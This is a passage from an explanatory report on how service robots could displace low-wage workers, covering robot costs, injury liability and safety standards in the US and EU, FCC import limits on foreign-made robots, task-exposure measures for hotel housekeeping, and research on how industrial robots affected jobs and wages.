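| $25 | 3.9 |
| $30 | 2.8 |

At 40% of human speed, the example robot costs about $12 per human-equivalent hour even without supervision, so an employer who can hire someone for $12 an hour would save nothing by using it. Robots would therefore pay off first in expensive cities such as San Francisco, and employers in low-wage regions would have reason to wait for faster or cheaper machines. If robots doubled their speed to 80% of a human's, the break-even ratio of robots to supervisors for replacing a $15-an-hour worker would fall from 17 to less than 3. No plausible rise in the minimum wage would lower the ratio nearly as much.

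A higher minimum wage can make robots less competitive if their operators earn it too. With one operator per robot at 40% speed, each extra dollar of hourly pay adds $2.50 to the cost of robot work and $1 to the cost of the same work done by a human. With ten robots per operator at the same speed, it adds 25 cents to the cost of robot work. Tau's service currently fits the first case, so a higher minimum wage in San Francisco would make its robots less competitive with human cleaners.

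## Safety rules, liability and import limits

A factory can put an industrial robot behind a fence and cut its power whenever someone opens the gate. A robot that clears tables or makes beds has to work where customers, children or patients can walk up to it. The cost of the injuries it causes could determine where employers are willing to use it.

### Falls, forceful movements and learned models

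Cutting the power makes most factory robots safe, but a walking robot that loses power falls over. If a robot of height *h* tips over like a rigid rod, its head hits the floor at a speed of √(3*gh*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For a robot 1.3 metres tall, that is about 6.2 metres per second, or 22 km/h. If it weighs 35 kilograms, it falls with about 220 joules of energy. A robot half as heavy falls just as fast, with half the energy. A real robot may buckle at the knees and land more gently, but it could still badly hurt a child standing next to it.

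A legged robot can also be dangerous when it tries to stay upright. Holson told Scientific American that a robot that starts to fall has to swing a leg forward very fast to catch itself, which takes a lot of energy. He prefers robots with arms and a head on a wheeled base, which he considers much easier to make safe. A robot with a wide wheeled base stays upright without power, so an emergency stop works much as it does in a factory. Its arms can still hit someone, and it can tip over if it reaches too far with a heavy load. It also can't climb stairs, which matters more in private homes than in hotels and hospitals with lifts.

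Putting a robot on wheels does not make its learned model easier to check. An engineer can read the rule in a conventional program that stops the arm when a person comes close, but a vision-language-action (VLA) model has no such rule to read. In *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) list certified robustness, a guarantee that a robot will behave safely under a defined range of disturbances, among the field's open problems. They also point out that a safety check can take so long that the right decision comes too late.

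Developers can add a separate, conventional program that limits the robot's speed and force regardless of the model's commands. These limits would prevent many bruises and broken bones, but a robot could stay within them and still hand a child a bowl of scalding soup, leave a puddle on a tiled floor or give a patient someone else's pills.

### Who pays for an injury

The table shows who might have to pay if a humanoid robot falls on a hotel guest and breaks the guest's wrist. American rules come mostly from state law and vary in detail. The European column describes the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

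| Party | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Robot maker | Liable for a manufacturing flaw, an unsafe design or an inadequate warning | Liable for a defect, without proof of carelessness |
| Model supplier | May be liable if the model is defective or the supplier helped build it into the robot | Liable if a defect in the model made the robot defective |
| Company operating the robot | Liable for its own carelessness and that of its employees | National law applies, unless the company imported or substantially modified the robot |
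| Owner of the premises | Liable for failing to take reasonable care to keep visitors safe | National law applies |

In many American states, someone who sues over a product's design must show that a reasonable alternative would have been safer. A guest hurt by a walking robot could argue that a wheeled base would have been safer, an argument that makers of wheeled robots largely avoid.

The operating company's duty of care may conflict with its need to save labour. In the earlier cost example, the robot could compete with a $20-an-hour worker only if each operator supervised about seven robots. If one of those robots hurt a guest while the operator was helping another robot, the guest's lawyer could argue that the company should have employed more operators.

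American workers' compensation generally pays the hotel's own staff for injuries without proof of fault and, in return, prevents them from suing the hotel. An injured housekeeper can still sue the robot's maker.

American courts have not settled whether software on its own counts as a product, although software built into a robot is an easier case. The revised EU directive explicitly covers software, including AI models and later updates. It also lets a court presume that a product was defective, which helps when a learned model is hard to examine. The court can do this if the maker withholds evidence it was ordered to disclose, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the injured person shows that a defect was likely. The directive does not cover property used only for business, so a hotel guest could claim for a broken personal laptop, but the hotel could not claim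 under it for a broken lobby lamp.

A second European law, the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It requires an independent body to assess machines whose safety functions rely on machine learning with self-evolving behaviour. This gives manufacturers a reason to use conventional software for those functions, even if a learned model controls everything else the machine does.

### Safety standards

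Standards are usually voluntary, but customers, insurers and courts can use them to judge whether a company took reasonable care. Most existing standards are written for robots that are fixed in place or stable when standing still, as the engineering association IEEE (2025) noted in a report on humanoids.

| Standard | Robots it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots | Revised in 2025 |
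| ISO 13482 | Service robots in personal and commercial use | 2014 edition, with a replacement in final draft in June 2026 |
| UL 3300 | Service robots, in the US and Canada | Published |
| IEC 63682 | Household robots | Draft in January 2026 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that must balance | Committee draft in June 2026 |

The last of these, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, would only partly fill the most obvious gap, because it applies to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It does not cover homes or commercial floor-cleaning robots, and a separate second part will deal with fitting the robots into a particular workplace. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, so the first part should be ready around mid-2028.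 Novanta sells robot components and belongs to the working group.

A walking robot in a hotel or home would instead come under the general standard for service robots. ISO's new edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, bases its requirements on the conditions under which robots and people touch.

Makers of wheeled service robots can already get them certified in the United States. ANSI's *Service, Communication, Information, Education and Entertainment Robots* (2025) describes the UL 3300 standard as covering commercial robots that run without a trained person stepping in. The federal workplace safety agency recently recognised the standard, according to IMPO's *Safety Group Gives First Certification to Customer-Facing Robot*. The testing company UL Solutions gave its first UL 3300 certificate for a robot used in public to Simbe's Tally, which rolls through shops scanning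 the shelves. Tally has no arms, so its certificate is little evidence of whether a robot that picks up knives and hot pans could pass.

### House rules and cameras

Companies currently limit the risk of putting robots in homes by restricting what the robots do and who is present. PYMNTS reported that Tau's robots do not use ladders, work outdoors, clean up biohazards or handle medication or cash, and that an adult has to stay home for the whole visit. 1X keeps families with young children out of its testing programme.

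These rules probably prevent some accidents, but they also make the robots less useful. A customer who has to wait at home loses much of the convenience of hiring a cleaner. A robot that can't touch medication could not do all of a home care aide's job, and many of the aide's clients could not safely supervise it.

In a lawsuit filed in November 2025, Figure's former head of product safety alleged that the company dismissed him after he warned that its robots could fracture a human skull. Figure denied the allegations and said it dismissed him for poor performance. The case is an employment dispute, so it would not settle who pays when a robot injures a customer.

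Cameras also create liability over privacy. Besides video, Tau's robots record depth data that show the layout of each room, according to Min. Tau disables the microphones and promises not to sell personal information or use the footage for behavioural advertising. But its terms give it a perpetual, worldwide licence to use the footage, PYMNTS reported. Deleting a customer's recordings on request would not by itself remove what a model had already learned from them.

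Even if a customer accepts these terms, a flatmate or a visiting child has not agreed to them. The problem is worse in care work, where the camera might record someone being washed. It is much smaller in a hotel laundry, where the camera records mostly sheets and staff.

### The US limits on foreign-made robots

Import rules already restrict which robots American employers can buy. Companies need authorisation from the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to import or sell most electronic devices. On 28 July 2026, the FCC (2026) added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List, which makes new models ineligible for that authorisation. The national security agencies behind the decision warned that foreign governments could take control of such robots remotely or use them to spy on Americans, and that relying on foreign suppliers was a risk.

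PYMNTS described the measure as a ban on Chinese-made humanoid and four-legged robots, but it is much broader. It applies to robots made in any foreign country, including those of American companies. The law firm Cooley (2026) explains that it covers ground robots that:

- move around and can work at a distance from their operator;
- weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any docking station;
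- have sensors, a network connection and software that controls them or collects data.

The import limits cover wheeled robots with arms, and even new robot vacuums, as FOX 4's *Robotic vacuums swept up in new US crackdown over national security risks* (2026) reported. Fixed robots are exempt, so a laundry could still buy a fixed, foreign-made folding station.

According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), the measure lets people keep using robots they already own and lets shops keep importing and selling models that the agency authorised earlier. It also does not affect purchases by the federal government. If Tau's Unitree model is already authorised, the company can therefore buy more units of it, but not a new model.

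Moving final assembly to the United States may not be enough to avoid the restriction. According to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*, American components must generally also make up more than 65% of the cost of all components, and this threshold rises to 75% in 2029, but commercially available off-the-shelf products are exempt from the component requirement. A mass-produced robot assembled in the United States might therefore avoid the restriction even with many Chinese parts.

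Other foreign-made robots need approval from the Department of War, which requires a plan to move production to the United States. Companies have until 1 January 2028 to apply. The law firm Morrison Foerster considers approval highly unlikely for companies that rely heavily on Chinese suppliers.

Until at least January 2029, older models can receive software updates that fix security flaws or keep the robots working, under a waiver the FCC issued with the original measure. Hardware changes need separate permission, and Cooley expects the agency to refuse changes that improve performance. The FCC granted the first hardware waiver for a robot in October, according to the law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup*. TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside* identified the recipient as Intel, which uses the robots in its factories.

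The restrictions could slow adoption by keeping cheaper machines out of the United States. In the cost example with ten robots per operator, buying a $50,000 robot instead of a $20,000 one would push the cost well above that of a worker. The effect would shrink as American production grew. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Did the FCC just ban foreign robots*, a think-tank commentary, welcomes the measure partly because it protects American manufacturers while they expand. The restrictions would not slow displacement in China or in other countries that keep buying Chinese robots.

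### How long liability could delay adoption

Holson says safety and reliability are the biggest remaining obstacles to home robots. Lawsuits, unfinished standards and nervous insurers could together delay the robots by years. But he also suggests that people may come to tolerate dangerous robots, as they tolerate cars, if the robots are valuable enough.

Insurance can make the risk affordable if accidents are rare enough. Suppose the average injury claim costs $100,000 and robots cause one claim per 100,000 hours of work. Claims would then cost $1 per robot-hour, or $2.50 per human-equivalent hour if the robot works at 40% of human speed. That would raise the cost in the example from $17 to just under $20, leaving almost no saving. With one claim per 10,000 hours, claims alone would cost $25 per human-equivalent hour, and the robot would be far too expensive. An insurer would also add its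 costs and a margin for uncertainty.

Waivers offer much less protection. American courts often enforce them for ordinary carelessness, but generally not for gross negligence or for injuries from a defective product. A waiver also does not bind a visitor who never signed it. The EU directive bars companies from excluding their liability by contract.

Keeping the public away from the robots is more promising because it prevents injuries. A restaurant could run robots in the kitchen, and an office could have them clean at night. Cooks, dishwashers, janitors and housekeepers do much of their work away from customers, and they hold about 5 million of the 13.1 million jobs in the six occupations listed at the start. Liability is therefore unlikely to delay robots for years across all low-wage service work. A long delay is much more plausible in home care, where robots have to touch frail people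 and so can't be kept apart from them.

Injury claims per robot-hour, reported separately for public and closed workplaces, would show whether this is right. Tau and Gatsby do not appear to have published their injury records or insurance premiums, and the records would still be too short to prove much. Even if Tau had sent two robots to each of 200 one-hour visits without hurting anyone, those 400 robot-hours would only show, by the rule of three, that injuries happen less than about once every 130 robot-hours.

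A larger fleet could quickly provide much better evidence. Showing that claims occur less than once per 100,000 hours would take 300,000 hours without a claim, or one year for 150 robots working 2,000 hours each. Showing that deaths occur less than once per 10 million hours would take 15,000 robots working the same hours for a year without a death. Insurers could therefore price common injuries long before anyone knew how often robots kill people.

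## How much of a service job consists of work a robot could take

Even a reliable, cheap and safe robot displaces people only from the tasks it can do, and most service jobs mix several kinds of task. Economists use exposure measures to estimate how much of a job could be automated. Their estimates for cooks and cleaners vary widely, largely because many of the measures leave out robots.

### How exposure measures work

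Most measures start from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes about 900 occupations and roughly 19,000 tasks. Researchers give each task *k* a score *a*ₖ for how well a machine could do it and a weight *w*ₖ for its share of the job:

exposure = Σ *w*ₖ × *a*ₖ

If a kitchen job were 70% cooking, with a score of 0.2, and 30% dishwashing, with a score of 0.8, its exposure would be 0.38.

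The task weights are rough because O*NET asks workers how often they do a task but not how long it takes. *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work* (Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) converts the answers into yearly counts, from 1 for a yearly task to 2,080 for an hourly one, and divides each count by the job's total. On average, the three most frequent tasks make up about 31% of a job by this method, which assumes that every task takes equally long. A housekeeper empties the bin and scrubs the bathroom in every room, so both tasks get the same weight, even though the bathroom takes several times as long.

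### Who or what assigns the scores

The best-known older measure did cover robots. In 2013, the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne trained a statistical model on hand-labelled judgements about 70 occupations, then used it to rate 702. The ratings were based on three bottlenecks to automation: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. By this measure, 47% of American jobs were at high risk. Dishwashers had a 0.77 probability of automation, and maids and housekeepers 0.69.

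*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compares those ratings with changes in employment in 70 occupations between 2019 and 2024. Employment fell by an average of 3% in high-risk occupations and 6% in moderate-risk ones, and rose by 8% in low-risk ones. These averages count every occupation equally. Without fashion models, whose numbers rose by 131%, the average fall in high-risk occupations would also be about 6%.

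The numbers of housekeepers and dishwashers each fell by 8%, but robots are an unlikely cause. Pay rose by 35% for housekeepers and 36% for dishwashers, compared with 22% in the low-risk group, which suggests that employers were short of workers. The pandemic also disrupted hotels and restaurants. Since other causes probably produced most of these 8% falls, they could easily produce a 10% shortfall.

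Another approach, by the economist Michael Webb, scores jobs' exposure to robots by matching the text of patents with job descriptions. Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026) point out in *How exposed is work to robotics?* that these scores reflect the machines of past decades, which engineers programmed for repetitive work, mostly in factories. A low score for making beds would therefore be little evidence of whether a robot that learns from demonstrations could do it.

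More recent measures often use a language model to do the scoring, and many cover only what language models can do. Gao and Huang (2026) show in *The atomic structure of work* how much these choices change the results. They had four language models break 1,961 work activities into small steps and vote on the best version, and stronger models settled most disputes. They grouped the resulting 15,817 steps by wording and compared them with several exposure measures. Physical work with tools scored 0.703 on Frey and Osborne's measure, 0.086 on ratings that GPT-4 produced in 2023, and 0.058 on Gao and Huang's own 2026 index.

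Gao and Huang acknowledge that part of the reversal over those 13 years comes from measuring different technologies. Frey and Osborne counted mobile robots, while the later measures concentrate on generative AI, and some treat physical tasks as unexposed by definition. Gao and Huang also don't weight their 15,817 steps by how long each takes, so the steps cannot show what share of a shift a robot could take.

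Measures based on chatbot use also miss work that robots could do. In March 2026, Anthropic published one that counts how much of each job's work appears in conversations with its Claude models. The Decoder reported that about 30% of workers, including cooks and bartenders, had no coverage. That is good evidence that cooks rarely use a chatbot for their work, but it doesn't show how much of that work, such as frying chips, a robot could do.

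### Measures that cover robots

Sartor and colleagues scored abilities instead of tasks. They listed 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping objects and moving over ground, and had a language model rate how closely each one relates to 52 human abilities, such as manual dexterity. An occupation scores highly if it depends on abilities closely related to those capabilities. The table compares their scores with an older measure of exposure to language models, both in standard deviations from the average occupation.

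| Job family | Exposure to robots | Exposure to language models |
|---|---|---|
| Building and grounds cleaning and maintenance | +0.69 | −1.12 |
| Food preparation and serving | +0.22 | −0.77 |
| Healthcare support | 0.00 | −0.36 |
| Personal care and service | −0.06 | −0.34 |

Cleaning and kitchen work appear to have little exposure to language models but are more exposed to robots than the average occupation. The score for healthcare support is a poor measure of home care's exposure, because it covers occupations with only 2.1 million workers and so can't include the 4.3 million home health and personal care aides.

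These scores rank occupations but do not predict when robots will be able to do the work. The researchers told the language model to assume that robots already had each capability, and they describe the results as an upper bound. Airline pilots rank 14th out of 774 occupations. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) instead scores tasks partly on how much they depend on tacit knowledge and how much training data exists. Construction is among the least exposed work in Schaal's index but is the most exposed job family in Sartor and colleagues' ranking.

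Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) comes closer to measuring what current robots can do. It finds that they can do about three-quarters of physical work in the United States, or 34% of all working hours, but mostly in limited settings. According to a Korean news report, *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026), the study distinguishes places designed for robots, such as assembly lines, from fairly orderly ones, such as warehouses, and unpredictable ones, such as roads. A hotel room with a guest's belongings on the floor is much less predictable than an assembly line, so the share of housekeeping work that robots can do today is probably much lower than three-quarters.

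Robots' abilities have grown slowly by this measure. Anthropic estimates that in a typical year they gained about 2% of the physical tasks still beyond them. At that pace, the share of physical work they can do would rise from 74% to about 76.5% in five years. For service jobs, how soon robots can do the same tasks in untidy places matters more, and the 74% would not rise if robots that could work only in a test kitchen became able to work in a busy one.

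Anthropic estimates that robots are cheaper than people for just 0.3% of job tasks, and that this share would take 40 years to reach 10% if robot prices keep falling at their past rate. 최 gives that rate as about 3% a year, which adds up to a 70% fall over 40 years. But IDTechEx's price forecast for humanoids implies a 68% fall in just six years. If that forecast is roughly right, the share would reach 10% in far less than 40 years.

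The most detailed international measure comes from *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026). It used a language model to classify 18,797 tasks in 124 countries by whether current technology could take over a meaningful part of each task at an acceptable quality and cost. The share of tasks exposed in this sense ranged from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. These figures don't measure how much work robots could take, because robotics is one of five kinds of technology in the atlas and a task can count as exposed even if people remain central to it. The comparison between countries is more useful here, because the atlas can rate the same cleaning job as exposed in one country and not in another.

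Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026), in *Measuring AI’s Economic Reach*, avoid mixing these questions by scoring each task separately for mental difficulty, physical difficulty and legal barriers. Their physical scale has five levels:

- purely digital work;
- sensing or moving around without handling objects;
- handling objects in a controlled workspace;
- handling objects in a variable one;
- work that requires continuous coordination under time pressure.

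They separate the top two levels by asking whether a five-second pause would cause failure. A robot can pause halfway through making a bed, but not while holding up a frail person. In March 2026, they judged that widespread use of robots in variable workspaces was still years away.

### A hotel housekeeper's shift

The table divides an eight-hour shift, in which a housekeeper cleans 14 rooms, into tasks. The times are illustrative, and real ones vary with the hotel and the guests. The last column gives the closest example to each task, from earlier sections, of robots used outside a laboratory.

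| Task | Minutes per shift | Closest use outside a laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Strip and make beds | 126 | Figure's robots in unfamiliar homes, 67% success |
| Clean bathrooms | 126 | 1X's Neo, with a remote operator |
| Vacuum and mop | 56 | Tau's robots in homes, without human help according to the company |
| Dust and wipe surfaces | 42 | Tau's robots, with a remote operator |
| Load and move the cart | 40 | Tray robots in restaurants, loaded by people |
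| Collect rubbish and used linen | 28 | Figure's robots tidying toys, 40% success |
| Restock towels and toiletries | 28 | Telexistence's robots restocking drinks in shops |
| Deal with guests | 20 | None |
| Check the room and report faults | 14 | None |
| Total | 480 | |

The automatable share depends on what counts as success. Vacuuming and mopping alone take 12% of the shift. Adding beds, rubbish and linen, which robots have attempted in some form without an operator, brings the share to 44%. Weighting those three tasks by the robots' success rates lowers it to 32%. Including tasks that robots have done under remote control raises the share to 79%, but those tasks still need a human operator, so much of that labour would move elsewhere instead of disappearing.

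Even 44% is on the high side, because Figure's robots made beds in homes, where they didn't have to fold hotel corners, and picking up toys is only loosely similar to collecting wet towels. But a hotel's rooms are nearly identical, which should make the work easier there than in homes.

The remaining 21% consists of moving the cart, restocking, checking rooms and dealing with guests. Some of this looks easy to automate. A hotel could buy a self-driving cart, and restocking a shelf is simpler than making a bed. Checking a room is harder, because the housekeeper has to notice a stain, a broken lamp or a passport under the pillow, and a robot that misses any of them may cost the hotel more than it saves on labour.

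### What happens to the remaining tasks

If robots take over 60% of a hotel's housekeeping work, the hotel may need 60% fewer housekeepers, slightly fewer, or the same number, depending on whether it can combine the remaining tasks into fewer jobs.

Suppose a workplace has *N* workers and robots take over a share *r* of their time. Combining the remaining tasks adds extra work *c*, such as walking between rooms, waiting for robots and correcting their mistakes, as a share of the original hours. The workplace also needs at least *M* people on site. The number of workers it then needs is

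the larger of *N* × (1 − *r* + *c*) and *M*

| Case, with robots taking 60% of the time | Workers before | Workers after | Jobs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large hotel combines all remaining tasks | 10 | 4 | 60% |
| Same hotel, with 10% extra work | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Same hotel, with one person needed on each of nine floors | 10 | 9 | 10% |
| Ten small inns with one housekeeper each | 10 | 10 | None |

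The housekeepers at the small inns could still lose pay, because an inn might cut an eight-hour shift to just over three hours. The shorter shift would still count as one job in employment figures.

Timing can also prevent regrouping. A home care aide might help a client wash at eight o'clock, cook and do laundry until ten, and then help with medication. A robot that took over the cooking and laundry would leave the aide with two short tasks two hours apart. The agency would save labour only if it could move the tasks closer together or send the aide to a nearby client in between.

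Most exposure measures, including all five sources behind the Bureau of Labor Statistics' exposure categories, treat a job's tasks as independent of one another. *Estimating the Task Content of Work* (Bouquet, Bagnoli and Sheffi, 2025) finds that the warehouse activities most exposed to AI take up the labour of about 380,000 full-time workers, or 17% of the workforce. Warehouses would need 380,000 fewer workers only if machines took over all of that labour and the remaining tasks could be regrouped perfectly into full-time jobs.

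The leftover tasks can also make automation too expensive. In 최's example, robots can weld, but automating the surrounding work, such as moving large parts, climbing ladders and checking quality, would cost about five times as much as a person. If an employer has to keep the welder for those tasks, a robot that only welds saves much less than welding's share of the job suggests.

Large hotels can regroup work more easily than most service employers because they have many similar rooms close together. Suppose robots took over 44% of housekeeping work at the hotels that adopted them, and those hotels combined the remaining work perfectly into fewer jobs. Total housekeeping employment would then fall by 10% once hotels employing about 23% of housekeepers had adopted the robots. If each hotel saved half as much labour, the same fall would require adoption by hotels employing about 45% of housekeepers.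 Both calculations leave out the productivity effect, in which cheaper cleaning might lead hotels to clean rooms more often.

### What would settle the size of the share

Better scoring alone cannot settle the question, because nobody knows how long the tasks take. Gao and Huang want researchers to record how workers in each occupation divide their time. For housekeeping, observers could time each task in a random sample of hotels, then have robots attempt the same tasks to the hotels' own inspection standards.

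A trial would also have to measure how much labour hotels save. A chain could choose 20 of 40 similar hotels at random to receive robots, then compare the paid minutes of human work per cleaned room in the two groups over several months. The count would have to include time spent by remote operators and anyone else who helped the robots. In the example shift, a room takes about 34 minutes of paid time, including moving the cart and dealing with guests. If robots took over the 44% and the hotels regrouped the remaining work, that would fall to about 19 minutes. If robots made most of the beds but the time stayed above 30 minutes, researchers could use the timed records to check whether housekeepers were spending the freed time helping the robots, redoing their work or waiting for the next task.

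## What industrial robots did to employment and wages

A robot that takes over part of a housekeeper's work can also affect the wider economy. Hotels may buy more cleaning if it becomes cheaper, customers may spend what they save on other things, and housekeepers who lose their jobs may compete with other workers for jobs. Economists have measured these effects for industrial robots, which have welded, painted and packed in factories for decades. Factories differ from hotels and restaurants in important ways, but industrial robots are the only kind that have been common long enough to affect employment across whole regions.

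### The task-based model

Much of this research builds on a model that Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) describe in *Robots and Jobs*. An industry makes its output from a range of tasks, numbered from 0 to 1. Robots are able to do the tasks from 0 up to a boundary θ, and only people can do the rest. Below the boundary, firms use whichever is cheaper. The saving from using a robot is

π = 1 − (robot's cost per unit of work ÷ worker's cost per unit of work)

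and firms buy robots only when π is positive.

Better technology raises the boundary θ. If θ rises from 0.2 to 0.3, displacement takes away 0.1 of the 0.8 of tasks that people used to do, or 12.5% of their work. The productivity effect works in the other direction by raising demand for labour in all the tasks that robots can't do. Customers also shift their spending towards industries that have become cheaper. Over a longer period, firms may invent new tasks for people, such as supervising a group of cleaning robots remotely. Acemoglu and Restrepo warn that some effects of this kind may emerge only slowly.

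Displacement depends on how many tasks robots take over, while the productivity effect depends on how much money they save. The worst machine for workers is therefore one that is only slightly cheaper than they are. Suppose a town's laundries employ 100 people at $20 an hour, have no other costs and pass on all savings to customers. Robots then take over the work of 30 people. If *c* is the new cost of a load relative to the old one and *ε* measures how strongly customers respond to prices, the laundries will employ

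workers = 70 × *c*^(−*ε*)

| Robot's cost per human-equivalent hour | Fall in price of laundry | Workers if *ε* = 1 | Workers if *ε* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $19 | 1.5% | 71 | 72 |
| $10 | 15% | 82 | 97 |
| $4 | 24% | 92 | 121 |

The robots do the same work in every row. If they cost $19 an hour, the laundries' prices barely change, so nearly all of the 30 jobs disappear. At $4 an hour, laundries with very price-sensitive customers end up employing more people than before.

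This is discouraging for the first years of service robots, because employers start buying a machine when it becomes slightly cheaper than a worker. In the earlier cost example, with ten robots per operator, the robot cost $17 per human-equivalent hour and a worker cost $20. The robots would at least create some work for operators, since at 40% of human speed, replacing 30 people would take 75 robots and seven or eight operators. Later price cuts would help workers, unless robots took over more tasks at the same time.

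### How to measure a town's exposure to robots

Acemoglu and Restrepo tested the model on 722 American commuting zones, which are areas where most residents also work. They had no count of robots in each area, so they estimated it from the industries there:

exposure to robots = Σ *ℓ*ᵢ × (Δ*M*ᵢ − *g*ᵢ × *M*ᵢ) ÷ *L*ᵢ

For each industry *i*, *ℓ*ᵢ is its share of the area's jobs, *M*ᵢ is its initial number of robots, Δ*M*ᵢ is the number of robots it added, *g*ᵢ is its output growth, and *L*ᵢ is its initial number of workers. The subtraction removes the robots that the industry needed just to keep up with its output growth.

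Suppose an industry starts with 10 robots per 1,000 workers and adds another 10 while its output grows by 30%. Three of the new robots only keep pace with output, so the other seven count toward exposure. If the industry provides a tenth of a town's jobs, it adds 0.7 robots per 1,000 workers to the town's exposure.

A simple comparison of exposed and unexposed areas could still mislead, because American carmakers might buy robots in response to union wage gains, or a recession in Detroit might change both hiring and robot purchases. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore predicted American robot purchases using an instrument, which was purchases by the same industries in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden. These countries were ahead of the United States in robotics, partly because their populations were ageing faster. A recession in Detroit does not make Swedish factories buy robots, so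 the part of American adoption that European adoption predicts should mostly reflect better technology.

The method would fail if something else had hurt the same industries on both continents. The industries that bought the most robots were not the ones that faced the most Chinese imports, which counts against Chinese competition, the obvious candidate. The areas with high exposure to robots after 1990 also had no unusual trends in employment or wages between 1970 and 1990. The car industry's location explains 67% of the differences in exposure between areas, which remains a weakness, but car-industry robots and other robots had similar effects when the researchers separated them.

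### Where "six jobs per robot" comes from

Between 1990 and 2007, one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered the share of an area's population in work by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77%, compared with other areas. For the country as a whole, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate smaller falls of 0.2 percentage points and 0.42%, because people elsewhere benefit from cheaper goods and from the profits from robots. The national figures are less certain because they depend on a model of trade between areas and on assumptions such as a 30% cost saving from robots.

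One robot per 1,000 workers is about 0.6 robots per 1,000 people, since many people don't work. Dividing the local fall in employment per person by the number of robots per person gives 0.0039 ÷ 0.0006, or roughly six jobs lost per robot. In an earlier version of the paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2017) put the number at 5.6.

| Estimate | Fall in share of people in work, per extra robot per 1,000 workers | Jobs lost per robot |
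|---|---|---|
| Local, 1990–2007 | 0.39 points | About 6 |
| Local, 1990–2014 | 0.25 points | About 4 |
| National, 1990–2007 | 0.20 points | 3.3 |

Local job losses were smaller over the longer period, but wages fell more, by about 1.1%. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that employers may have rehired some people as wages kept falling.

Only about a third of the six local jobs lost for each robot were in manufacturing. Most of the rest were in businesses such as construction, shops and personal services, whose customers had less to spend. Factory robots have therefore already indirectly put some low-wage service workers out of work.

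The estimate of six jobs lost per industrial robot does not apply to new service robots. A million service robots working full-time at 40% of human speed would do the work of only 400,000 people, whereas Acemoglu and Restrepo assumed that each industrial robot does the work of three people. The knock-on losses would also differ, because they depend on how much the displaced workers earned and where they spent it.

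Acemoglu and Restrepo caution that the effects may change once robots are widespread. Forecasts of robot numbers are another source of error. In 2020 they cited a consultancy's aggressive scenario in which the United States would add 5.25 robots per 1,000 workers by 2025, or about 630,000 machines. *Automation and Disability* (Vu and Yin, 2026) puts the total American stock in 2023 at only about 382,000.

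The total effect on the United States was small by the standard of a 10% fall in five years. A local decline of 0.39 points is about 1% of employment, and the country took 14 years to add one robot per 1,000 workers. Competition from Chinese imports reduced employment about two and a half times as much. These figures are averages over all jobs, but the losses were concentrated among groups such as machinists, assemblers and welders. About three-quarters of the additional people without jobs had stopped looking for work, so most of the fall in employment did not show up in the unemployment rate.

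A 2026 study by Vu and Yin used the same method with data up to 2019 and found that employment fell most among people aged 16 to 24 and 55 to 64. They attribute a fall of 3.7 percentage points in employment among workers without disabilities to robots added between 1993 and 2014. That total needs more caution because, if it is the effect of the average increase of 1.58 robots per 1,000 workers, it is about six times as large per robot as Acemoglu and Restrepo's local estimate.

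Robots can also lower the earnings of people who keep their jobs, a loss that a study counting only jobs would miss. Petrova, Schubert and colleagues (2026), in *Robotization and occupational mobility*, used more than 18 million résumés to estimate what people in each occupation and area could expect to earn over their careers. One more robot per 1,000 workers reduced these expected earnings by about 1.5%, or $3,360. Two-thirds of the loss came from lower wages, and a third came from fewer moves into better-paid occupations.

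### Why Germany's results differ

Germany has far more robots per worker than the United States, yet total employment there barely changed. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) applied a similar method to 402 German regions between 1994 and 2014. Each additional robot was associated with 1.7 fewer manufacturing jobs and 2.0 more jobs in other sectors.

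The margins of error are wide enough that, by the researchers' more conservative calculation, neither the loss of manufacturing jobs nor the gain in service jobs is clearly different from zero. Nearly all the gains were in business services, which include computing, security and cleaning, with hardly any in hotels and restaurants. Some of the growth may also reflect outsourcing. If a carmaker moves its cleaners to an outside contractor, the statistics show a loss in manufacturing and a gain in services, even though the same people are doing the same work.

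German factory workers mostly kept their jobs. Robots made them more likely to stay at the same plant, often in a new and better-paid role, while the plants hired fewer young people. Workers who had to leave their plant lost a lot of income. Service employers with high turnover could likewise cut jobs by hiring less, but a small hotel has fewer other roles for its housekeepers than a car factory has for its welders.

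Germany's labour protections and car exports probably helped. Job losses were concentrated in regions with weaker unions, which suggests that labour protections encouraged firms to retrain people. The gains outside manufacturing came mainly from robots in the car industry, which exports a large share of its output. A carmaker that becomes more efficient can sell more cars abroad, an option restaurants lack because they depend on nearby diners.

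### Growing adopters and shrinking rivals

Studies of individual firms in France, Spain, Canada, Denmark and the United States found that those that bought robots generally hired more people afterwards. But these firms were often already growing faster, and some of their growth came from taking business from competitors. Brown's *A new study measures the actual impact of robots on jobs* describes a French study in which manufacturers with robots became more productive and profitable, but employment in their industries fell.

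*Robots and Workers* (Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen, 2025) found the same pattern in the Netherlands as the French study, which Acemoglu also worked on. It linked customs records of robot imports to data on firms and their employees from 2009 to 2020. Firms that adopted robots increased their output by about 15% and total hours worked by about 4%, compared with similar firms that did not. When robot users gained a typical amount of market share (one standard deviation), hours worked at rival firms fell by 6%.

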